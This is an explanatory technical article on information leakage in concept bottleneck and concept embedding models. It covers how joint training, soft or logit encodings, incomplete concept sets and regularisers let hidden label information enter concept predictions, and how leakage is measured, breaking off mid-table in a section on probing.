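# How regularisation can worsen concept leakage in interpretable models

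## Concept bottleneck models and what it means for them to leak

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network designed to be interpretable. It first predicts a set of named, human-readable concepts from the input, then predicts a label from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might estimate attributes such as wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then predict the species from those attributes. A user can read the predicted concepts to see what the label is based on, and correct any that look wrong.

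This assumes that each predicted concept means only what its name says, but often it carries extra information. The number for "black wing" may also contain hints about the species or the beak that the wing's colour alone does not provide. Researchers call this information leakage. It matters because someone reading the concepts cannot see it. Developers can constrain a model during training in several ways, and experiments have found that some of these constraints increase leakage, although one might expect them to reduce it.

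### The two-step design

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea under this name and tested it on two tasks. In the first, the model identified birds in a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated for 112 yes-or-no attributes. In the second, which used 36,369 knee x-rays, the model graded the severity of osteoarthritis by way of ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

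A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder $g$ maps the input $x$ to the concept predictions $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the head $f$ maps those predictions to a predicted label $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. In the bird model, the encoder was a large image network and the head was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the 112 concept predictions.

Training requires the input, the true concepts $c$ and the true label $y$ for every example. A concept loss $L_c$ measures how far the predicted concepts lie from the true ones, and a label loss $L_y$ does the same for the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses:

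- Independent training fits the encoder and the head separately, both on true concepts: $g^* = \arg\min_g L_c(g(x), c)$ and $f^* = \arg\min_f L_y(f(c), y)$.
- Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head on the encoder's predictions: $f^* = \arg\min_f L_y(f(g^*(x)), y)$.
- Joint training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum: $g^*, f^* = \arg\min_{g,f} \left[ \lambda L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) \right]$.

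The factor λ is the concept weight. When λ = 0, training does not use the concepts, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the limit as λ goes to infinity. Joint training uses the label loss to update the encoder, whereas independent and sequential training do not.

On the bird task, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. A standard network with no concept supervision misclassified 17.5%. All three CBMs had concept error rates of about 3%, so joint training improved species accuracy by about four points without visibly reducing concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe joint training as allowing the model's version of the concepts "to be refined to improve predictive performance". Later work on leakage mostly examines what this refinement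 consists of.

### What the head receives, and how a person can intervene

Concepts can reach the head as hard values (0 or 1), soft values (probabilities between 0 and 1) or logits (unbounded scores that a sigmoid function would turn into probabilities). The choice affects how much extra information the concepts can carry. Logits of 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of about 95% and more than 99%, so both amount to "yes" for most purposes, but in a linear head a logit of 6 contributes twice as much as a logit of 3.

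The joint bird model passed logits to its head. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid's squashing effect made optimisation harder. The error would also rise if probabilities carried less extra information to the head than logits did, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) widen the channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed them for datasets with an incomplete concept set, one that lacks some of the input information relevant to the label. For each concept $i$ the encoder of a CEM produces a vector $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present", a vector $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent" and a probability $\hat{p}_i$, and the head receives the mixture

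$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\hat{c}_i^-.$$

With 16 numbers to a vector, the 112 bird attributes would give the head 1,792 numbers in place of 112.

All these variants allow interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value and the head predicts again. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can mark the concept as absent and read the new grade. On the x-ray task, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. To correct a soft or hard concept, the person sets it to 0 or 1. Logits have no natural "true" value, so for the birds Koh and colleagues set the logit to its 5th percentile in the training data if the attribute was absent, and to its 95th if it was present. In a CEM the person sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 0 or 1, which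 selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors are computed from the input, so even a corrected concept carries information about the particular image.

Interventions can also test for leakage. Koh and colleagues trained one joint x-ray model with a concept weight of only 0.01, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. The head had come to depend on some feature of the predictions that the true values lacked.

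### Entropy and mutual information

To say precisely what the predictions contain beyond the concepts, researchers borrow two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(z)$ of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information $I(z; w)$ is the amount by which knowledge of $w$ reduces the uncertainty about $z$:

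$$I(z; w) = H(z) - H(z \mid w),$$

where $H(z \mid w)$ is the average uncertainty about $z$ that remains for someone who knows $w$.

Suppose two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so that $y = c_1$ OR $c_2$. The label is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If $c_1 = 1$, the label must be 1 and no uncertainty remains. If $c_1 = 0$, the label equals $c_2$ and one bit of uncertainty remains. The average is 0.50 bits, so knowing $c_1$ removes 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the label, and $I(c_1; y) = 0.31$. Because the two concepts are independent, $I(c_1; c_2) = 0$.

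Mutual information is an average, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) raises as an objection to its use in computer security. It can therefore be low even when a concept prediction completely reveals the label in a few rare cases.

### Two forms of leakage

True concepts ought to be informative about the label, since otherwise there would be no point in predicting them. They are usually informative about one another too, as when birds with black wings tend to have black tails. Leakage is the excess over these baselines. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2026, distinguish two forms:

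- Concepts-task leakage occurs when a learned concept tells more about the label than the true concept does: $I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$.
- Interconcept leakage occurs when learned concepts tell more about one another than the true concepts do: $I(\hat{c}_i; \hat{c}_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$.

Parisini and colleagues turn their two inequalities into numerical scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses nearly the same pair of inequalities, but compares a learned concept with the true value of the other concept, $I(\hat{c}_i; c_j)$.

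Parisini and colleagues illustrate how the excess can do harm with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. In training, the model can learn to encode signs of metastasis in the number for tumour grade. A clinician who reads the grade then misses part of what drives the recommendation, and correcting the grade changes the recommendation in a way unrelated to the correction's clinical meaning.

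Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in the knee x-ray data in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each with a predictor that used that concept's true value. The predictors using true values had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Since a single clinical concept cannot support that accuracy, the number in the bottleneck must have held other information about the grade. Sequentially trained one-concept models had errors between 0.56 and 0.76, much closer to those of the predictors using true values.

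Some authors define leakage for the concept layer as a whole. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take it to be the information about the label that the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows all the true ones:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also describes leakage as information from outside the concept set. The two kinds of definition agree on the biopsy model, where the hidden information is in none of the concepts, but they can disagree when one concept carries information that belongs to another.

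### The OR task

The task $y = c_1$ OR $c_2$ illustrates both forms of leakage. The table below gives three idealised versions of the first learned concept, again assuming that the two true concepts are independent coin tosses. The information values follow from the definitions.

| Value of the learned first concept when $(c_1, c_2)$ is (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Accuracy for $c_1$ at a threshold of 0.5 | Bits about the label | Bits about $c_2$ |
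|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the true concept) | 100% | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (a copy of the label) | 75% | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The version in the middle row never gets the first concept wrong. Yet when the first concept is absent, the difference between 0.05 and 0.40 reveals the second concept and therefore the label. Concept accuracy does not detect this. The version that copies the label does make mistakes, but only when $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 1$, because the true concept is then 0 and the label is 1. Under the definition of Makonnen and colleagues, none of the three versions leaks. The two true concepts already determine the label, so $H(y \mid c)$ is zero and the predictions cannot add any information about it. Only the per-concept definition captures whether each concept still means what it is named for.

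Parisini and colleagues trained real models on a task of this form. The input is seven trigonometric functions of hidden random variables, each concept records whether one of those variables is positive, and the label is again the OR of two concepts. They plotted the distribution of the first concept's predicted value on test data for three models.

In the hard model, which used independent training and binary concepts, the predictions gathered near 0 and 1 much as the true concept does, apart from a peak near 0.5 for inputs on which the model was uncertain. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the predicted value also varied with the second concept and the label, as in the middle row of the table. With a threshold of 0.5, this model had essentially the same concept accuracy as the hard one. In a soft model with λ = 0.01, the value for the first concept very strongly predicted both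 the label and the second concept, and its distribution looked more like the label's than the first concept's. The last row of the table shows the extreme version of this.

The joint loss explains the drift because, at λ = 0.01, it gives concept loss a hundredth of the weight of label loss. If the prediction for the first concept rises when only the second is present, the weighted concept loss rises only slightly, and the head gains a second indication that the label is 1. As the researchers intervened by replacing more concept predictions with true values, the hard model's task accuracy rose steadily, and the models with more leakage did worse.

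These are three models on a toy problem, so the plots illustrate leakage but are weak evidence of how large it is elsewhere. The hard model differs from the soft ones in both training regime and encoding, so only the comparison between the two soft models isolates the effect of the concept weight. The two concepts fully determine the label, and a linear head can express OR exactly, since the label is 1 whenever $c_1 + c_2$ is at least 1. The soft models therefore leaked even though no concept was missing and the head was adequate.

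Parisini and colleagues regard hard models as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) are less sure, because they found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts can together capture a good deal about the input.

### What counts as a regulariser

If weak concept supervision makes leakage more likely, the natural remedy is to add restrictions to the model, usually called regularisation. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) notes that definitions of the term vary, and uses it for any supplementary technique that aims to make a model generalise better, meaning perform better on data it has not seen.

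Papers on concept models use "regularisation" at least as loosely. Makonnen and colleagues call λ the regularisation parameter. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes λ only as the weight of concept performance relative to task performance, and uses "regularisation" for dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) uses the term for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues use it for a CEM training rule that randomly replaces predicted concept probabilities with true values so that the model learns to respond to interventions. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a term to the joint loss that directly penalises concepts-task leakage.

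Studies of leakage can usefully define a regulariser broadly, as any term or training rule added to restrict what a model learns. This definition covers all of the following cases and helps show which part of the model each one restricts. Weight decay on the head limits how the head can combine concepts. A higher λ ties the concept predictions more closely to their annotations. Koh and colleagues suggested regularising a side channel, a route from input to label that bypasses the named concepts.

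None of these removes the label loss, which still rewards any information that helps to predict the label, whatever its path. In the first CBM experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of their x-ray model with a single linear layer. Concept and task accuracy before intervention hardly changed, but correcting the concepts helped less than before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more restricted model is more faithful. Koh and colleagues called the result surprising and did not explain it. Why might a regulariser, which also restricts a model, increase leakage?

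## How extra information enters the concept predictions

A regulariser can block one path for information that helps predict the label but leave others open. Following how training changes a single concept prediction helps to show which paths exist.

### Joint training

Joint training uses gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each number in the model would alter the loss, then shifts that number in the direction that lowers it. Because the joint loss includes the label loss, the label loss affects the numbers in the encoder as well as those in the head.

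Take one concept with true value $c$. The encoder produces a logit $z$, and the head receives the probability $\hat{c} = \sigma(z)$, where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose that the label is also 0 or 1, that the head is linear with weight $w$ on this concept and a sigmoid at the end, and that both losses are cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities. The gradient of the joint loss with respect to $z$ is then

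$$\lambda(\hat{c} - c) + w(\hat{y} - y)\,\hat{c}(1 - \hat{c}).$$

The first term comes from the concept loss and pulls the prediction towards the annotation. The second comes from the label loss and moves the prediction in whichever direction improves the predicted label, regardless of the concept's true value.

For example, let the concept be absent ($c = 0$) and the label be 1, with $\hat{y} = 0.8$ and $w = 4$. The label term pushes the concept prediction up and the concept term pushes it down. If $\hat{y}$ and $w$ stay fixed, the two balance at $\hat{c} = 1 - \lambda/0.8$, which gives three different outcomes:

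- At λ = 1 there is no balance point. The concept term is always stronger, and the prediction falls towards 0.
- At λ = 0.5 the prediction settles at 0.375.
- At λ = 0.1 it settles at 0.875, and the model wrongly reports the concept as present.

In images where the concept is absent and the label is 0, both terms push the prediction towards 0. At λ = 0.5, when the concept is absent, the head receives about 0.375 if the label is 1 and about 0 if the label is 0. As in the OR task, both values count as a correct "absent", but the difference between them reveals the label. A soft concept can also vary above the threshold and still count as "present". These numbers are illustrative, because $\hat{y}$ and $w$ also change in real training.

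Parisini and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. One of their datasets, 3dshapes, consists of computer-generated images of coloured solids, with six binary concepts and 12 classes. Two soft models, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, predicted both the concepts and the labels with 100.0% accuracy. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The head of the λ = 0.1 model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, but the accuracy of the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points short of that reference. The λ = 0.01 model's concept predictions had all been on the correct side of the threshold, but its head relied on their exact values.

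A finer measure of concept error can detect some of this movement. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* examines jointly trained models that classify news articles from text and images, and measures concept error as the distance between predicted and annotated values. Concepts with large errors had significantly more concepts-task leakage than the rest, and concepts with more concepts-task leakage tended to have more interconcept leakage. These correlations do not show whether the error or the leakage came first. A concept that is hard to detect may leave more room in its prediction for other information, but the label term also increases the error when it pulls a prediction away from its annotation.

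### Sequential training

Training the encoder before the head can reduce leakage but does not always prevent it. Margeloiu and colleagues recommended this sequential training, and their one-concept x-ray models leaked less with it. Mahinpei and colleagues later showed that leakage can occur even when the encoder never receives the label, so the label loss is not the only cause.

Mahinpei and colleagues ran their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every remaining image, so a head that used only their true values should have been right 50% of the time. The encoder was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a sigmoid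 output. They trained it on the concepts alone, froze it, and then trained a head of the same design on its output probabilities. The head reached 69% accuracy.

Extra information enters the concept predictions because a classifier's probability for "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary it draws between "4" and "not 4". With no 4s in the data, every image should get a low probability, but how low depends on where it lies among the images. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the encoder's outputs with the first principal component of the data, the single direction along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". That component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

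This may have worked only because 4 and 5 are themselves digits, and so related to the task. To check, the researchers replaced them with meaningless concepts. They drew random hyperplanes (flat boundaries) through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by the side it fell on. The images showed the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to separate odd from even. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for heads given the binary values and for heads given the encoder's probabilities.

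| Number of random concepts | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network given the pixels directly reached 99%, so the soft predictions of 100 random concepts carried most of the images' information about the task. Mahinpei and colleagues doubt hard concepts because of the rise in the hard column. However, the true value of each concept is the side of a hyperplane on which the image falls. If leakage means information beyond the true value, the hard column is the baseline and only the difference between the columns is leakage.

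### A geometric explanation

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with data simple enough to draw. A single-layer encoder multiplies the input by a set of weights, which amounts to projecting each data point onto a line. The sigmoid then maps positions on the line to values between 0 and 1. The points stay in the same order, so the concept prediction retains part of the data's original structure.

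Their first dataset has four clusters of points in a plane, one for each combination of a binary concept and a binary label. Knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. The cluster centres are at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is absent in the lower two clusters and present in the upper two, while the label alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 from lowest to highest. An encoder that used only height, with a weight of 1, would give the four centres concept probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. All four are on the correct side of 0.5, but each cluster still has its own range of values, so a flexible head can use them to predict the label.

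A linear head could use only part of this information, because it can place only one cut on the scale from 0 to 1. With alternating labels, the best cut classifies three of the four clusters correctly. A model's gain from such information therefore depends on its head as well as its encoder.

Lockhart and colleagues used a head that assigns each point the majority label among its three nearest neighbours. This let them test whether the concept predictions contained usable information without relying on a second neural network to train properly. They also repeated the digit test. Their description of it differs from the original, with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and one hidden layer instead of two, but the results were similar, at 67.3% accuracy with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones. When they left the missing digits in, accuracy was 64.2% with soft concepts and 59.6% with hard ones.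 The 59.6% is close to the 60% that the concepts themselves allow, since they determine the answer for about a fifth of the images and guessing is right half the time on the rest.

These experiments show that sequentially trained models can leak, but not that they leak as much as jointly trained ones. Mahinpei and colleagues ran no joint model on the digit tasks. Parisini and colleagues write that the two kinds of model leak similarly, but they cite Mahinpei and colleagues for this, and they trained all the soft models in their own experiments jointly. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) still describes sequential training as a way to mitigate leakage, because the encoder trains separately from the label. This fits the x-ray results if "mitigate" means reduce. Sequential training removes the pressure to store label information in the concepts,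 but the head can still use any structure the encoder happens to preserve.

### Hard concepts, and the value of uncertainty

Both sets of experiments found more leakage with soft concepts than with hard ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with finding that hard concepts cause significantly more leakage than soft ones, which appears to be a mistake. In Mahinpei and colleagues' paper, soft concepts helped the head more in every comparison with random concepts. Parisini and colleagues also measured leakage in hard models on several datasets, and neither of their scores differed significantly from zero.

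*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) includes the comparison in its definition of leakage. It adapts the definition from Makonnen and colleagues by replacing the true concepts with hard ones.

Thresholding every prediction would remove this extra information but also discard the model's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which all points with label 0 came from overlapping clusters, so nobody could determine their concept. The concept was clear for points with the other label. A concept prediction near 0.5 therefore correctly reflects uncertainty, but it also indicates that the label is 0.

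Lockhart and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to keep the uncertainty without the leakage. Ordinary dropout operates only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout stays on during prediction, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. They thresholded each run's output to 0 or 1 and averaged the results, so an average near 0.5 meant the runs were split almost evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting label predictions.

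| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Average of hard predictions under dropout | Average of soft predictions under dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to label | 49.5% | 85.6% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Odd or even, concept digits missing | 50.5% | 67.3% | 50.2% | 64.9% |
| Overlapping clusters, doubt indicates label | 51.9% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

Averaging hard predictions kept accuracy at chance on the first two datasets, where any accuracy above chance would have to come from leakage. On the third, it recovered most of the available accuracy. Averaging soft predictions barely reduced leakage. Dropout therefore helped only when combined with thresholding.

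The third dataset also shows a problem with the term "leakage". Informative doubt counts as concepts-task leakage because it gives the head more information about the label than the concept's true value would, yet Lockhart and colleagues treat it as a legitimate part of the prediction. A reader can understand a value of 0.5 as "unsure", but could not tell from a value of 0.27 that it stands for a particular species or grade.

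### Incomplete concept sets

Encoding extra information in the concept predictions can reduce the label loss more when the concepts lack something that the label depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this incompleteness as $I(y; x \mid c) > 0$ and argues that it is usual in real datasets, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect with three independent hidden variables. Each concept recorded whether one variable was positive, and the label was 1 if at least two of them were. They trained joint models with all three concepts, and others with the third concept left out. For someone who knows only the first two, the label is certain when they agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise depends on the toss of a coin. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. (The paper puts the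 ceiling at about 83%, but a network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly 75%.)

The joint models with two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy for every concept weight up to 0.1. Their AUC reached 0.999, compared with 0.875 for the network trained on the true concepts. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

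The researchers then measured how well each concept prediction could be used to predict the missing third concept. If each prediction had contained information only about its own concept, the AUC would have been about 0.5. In the two-concept model, it was 0.75 for the first prediction and 0.74 for the second. In the model with all three concepts, the same two predictions had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66 for the third concept. Including the third concept therefore reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes leakage to labels that the concepts do not fully determine. These results show that such labels make leakage worse, but that it also occurs without them.

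Mahinpei and colleagues also added a third unit to the bottleneck, with no concept attached, hoping that it would represent the missing third concept. It did not do so reliably. Its AUC for that concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs. The two named concepts still predicted the missing one with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so adding the unit did not stop them from carrying information about it.

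Parisini and colleagues measured the effect more widely by training soft models on five datasets, each with a low, an intermediate and a high concept weight. They compared complete concept sets with sets from which they had removed a substantial part. To check how much the removed concepts mattered, they trained a separate head on the true values of the remaining concepts. The table lists this head's accuracy as the reference accuracy.

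| Dataset | Concepts removed | Reference accuracy, complete set | Reference accuracy, incomplete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (numerical data) | 1 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 2 of 5: horizontal and vertical position | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes (coloured solids) | 2 of 6: object colour and orientation | 100% | 65.5% |
| CUB (bird photographs) | 90 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
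| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 8 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

TabularToy is a version of the three-variable task. Its hidden variables are correlated, so the first two concepts agree more often, which puts the reference accuracy slightly above 75%.

Leakage was higher with the incomplete concept set in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and concept weight, which included both artificial datasets and photographs. At low concept weights, the models with missing concepts predicted the label about as well as those with complete sets, even though a head using only the remaining true concepts would have done far worse. At high weights, the accuracy of the models with missing concepts fell. The researchers removed concepts they knew to be important, so the effect might be smaller in a real dataset with smaller gaps.

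Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with fewer and fewer concepts. As the concept set shrank, models whose training limits leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy than the others. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting a concept made the label prediction worse in more cases when the concept set was less complete.

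A head that is too simple to express the true relation between the concepts and the label can create a similar shortage, even when no concept is missing.

### Encodings richer than the annotation

The other condition is that the concept predictions have spare capacity. The annotations are usually binary, so any encoding that can take more than two values can carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues compared soft and logit models over a range of concept weights. Raising the weight reduced leakage in both, but less effectively in the logit models, whose lowest leakage was higher than that of the soft models on every dataset. At low concept weights, both leaked heavily and the encoding made little difference.

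Extra capacity alone does not fully explain this. The sigmoid converts each logit into exactly one probability, so in principle the two encodings hold the same information. The gradient suggests a further reason. When the head receives the logit itself, the factor $\hat{c}(1 - \hat{c})$ disappears from the label term:

$$\lambda(\hat{c} - c) + w(\hat{y} - y).$$

When a concept is absent, the concept term shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches 0. In a soft model, the label term shrinks at the same rate, so a large enough λ overcomes it. In a logit model, the label term does not shrink. If $w = 1$, the label is 1 and $\hat{y} = 0.8$, the two terms balance at $\hat{c} = 0.2/\lambda$, which is 0.2 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 10. The corresponding logits are about −1.4 and −3.9. For images with label 0, both terms keep pushing the logit lower. Raising the concept weight λ therefore moves both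 groups further below the threshold, but the head can still separate them.

The bird model had higher error when Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead of logits, and the two explanations for this may share a cause. Squashing the logits into probabilities weakens the signal from the label to the encoder, which makes both the task and leakage harder to learn.

Squashing also matters in sequential training, where no label signal reaches the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while a network given the features directly reached 99.3%. A sequential model with unbounded concept outputs reached 95.9%, because its encoder had barely altered the layout of the data. With sigmoid outputs, accuracy was 89.5%, because the sigmoid distorted the layout and made the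 boundary between the labels harder for the head to learn.

Models that pass a vector for each concept have even more room for extra information. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result for CEMs on the bird data, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left species accuracy essentially unchanged. Such a model evidently does not need the named concepts to identify the species.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the leakage scores of several designs. An ordinary CBM had a concepts-task score of 0.052 and an interconcept score of 0.012. A CEM scored 0.098 and 0.024, and a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution, scored 0.108 and 0.041. This ordering is consistent with richer encodings leaking more, although each figure comes from a single training run. Parisini and colleagues caution that mutual information estimates for single numbers cannot be compared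 with those for vectors, so such comparisons depend on which part of a CEM the score uses.

An energy-based CBM has the lowest scores in that comparison, 0.002 and 0.000, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. It therefore does not need hidden information about the label in its concept predictions, but those predictions also do not explain how it predicts the label.

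### Where blocked information goes

The experiments with missing concepts suggest that when the label loss rewards information that the meanings of the named concepts cannot convey, training generally tends to encode it in some other way. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts, the missing information reappeared in the exact values of those that remained. When a high concept weight restricted those values too, label accuracy fell.

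The rule does not explain all leakage. In sequential training, the encoder preserves structure from the input even though training does not reward this. Soft models also leaked on the OR task, although no concept was missing.

The rule implies that a regulariser's effect depends on what it leaves unrestricted. A penalty on the head limits how the model can combine concepts, but the encoder can do some of the combining beforehand and pass on the result inside a concept prediction, which would increase leakage. A penalty on the concept predictions could reduce leakage, but if the model also has a side channel, the predicted label may come to depend more on that channel and less on the concepts.

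## How leakage is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Researchers have to measure leakage to know whether a regulariser has reduced it or merely moved it. They cannot observe mutual information directly, so they estimate it from a finite set of examples or substitute something easier to compute, such as the accuracy of a small classifier. These measures compare different things, so a model can appear to leak by one measure but not by another.

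### Accuracy after intervention

The simplest test is to intervene on the concepts by replacing their predicted values with the true ones. If the head relied on extra information in the predictions, this removes it and label accuracy falls. The test revealed the leakage in the x-ray and 3dshapes models with λ = 0.01.

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) compared two CBMs trained on dSprites. One passed probabilities to its head and the other passed logits. Both had similar concept and task accuracy, but correcting randomly chosen concepts made the probability model more accurate and the logit model much less accurate. The two models were also corrected differently, since a person has to pick a stand-in value for a logit. A comparison of two logit models corrected in the same way again linked failed interventions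 to high impurity scores.

The intervention test works poorly for CEMs, because even a corrected concept reaches the head as a vector computed from the image. Any extra information in that vector survives the correction, so accuracy can stay high however much the model leaks. CEM training can also keep accuracy high, because it randomly inserts true concept values, as the test does. Interventions therefore measure one consequence of leakage, and a model that leaks can still do well on them.

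### Accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow

Another approach is to train the best possible predictor on the true concepts and check whether the CBM does better. Mahinpei and colleagues made this comparison on a task where the true concepts allowed only 75% accuracy, and their two-concept models exceeded 90%. A surplus of that size is hard to explain without leakage, but the absence of a surplus is much weaker evidence that a model does not leak. In the OR task, the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, so no model can exceed the reference, even one whose first concept copies the label.

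The reference also depends on which labels count as true. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the bird dataset that most CBM papers use. In the original annotations, one crowd worker described each photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced these with a majority vote for each species, so every image of a species has the same 112 labels. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. For instance, the majority-vote labels give a bird's leg colour even when its legs are out of view.

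No two species have the same set of majority-vote labels, so those labels identify the species completely. The per-image annotations are much less informative. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on them, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Their jointly trained CBM reached 72.6%. The same model is therefore 27 points below the accuracy possible with majority-vote labels and 35 points above the best result from per-image annotations.

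Neither reference is clearly right. With majority-vote labels, an encoder gets credit for reporting features that are not visible. Per-image labels contain mistakes and reduce gradual visual evidence to yes or no, so a faithful model might legitimately beat 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues treat that figure as the centre of a plausible range.

Makonnen and colleagues make the same comparison in units of information. Their definition of leakage, $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, asks what the predictions add for someone who knows all the true concepts. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier $p_b$ to predict the label from the true concepts, and another, $p_a$, to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Leakage is the average improvement in the log-probability of the correct label over $N$ examples:

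$$\hat{I}(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p_a(y_n \mid \hat{c}_n, c_n) - \log p_b(y_n \mid c_n)\right].$$

Tests of the estimate on artificial data varied how many input features influenced the predicted concepts and the label without influencing the true concepts. As that number decreased over 30 levels, the estimated leakage fell in nearly every configuration. The size and steadiness of the fall varied with the classifier, and boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This can happen because the estimate is a difference between two imperfect classifiers, and the one with more inputs can do worse. The tests are better evidence that the estimate moves in the right direction than that its value in bits is accurate.

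On the standard bird labels, as on the OR task, the true concepts determine the label, so this kind of leakage is zero for every model. The measure therefore cannot show whether a regulariser has helped on either task.

### Probing the concept scores

Saralajew and colleagues also tested where a trained model holds information about the species. They froze each model and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from different parts of it. The table gives the probes' accuracies, with separate models for the two kinds of concept label.

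| Concept labels and model | Model's own prediction | Probe on concept probabilities | Probe on thresholded probabilities | Probe on concept vectors |
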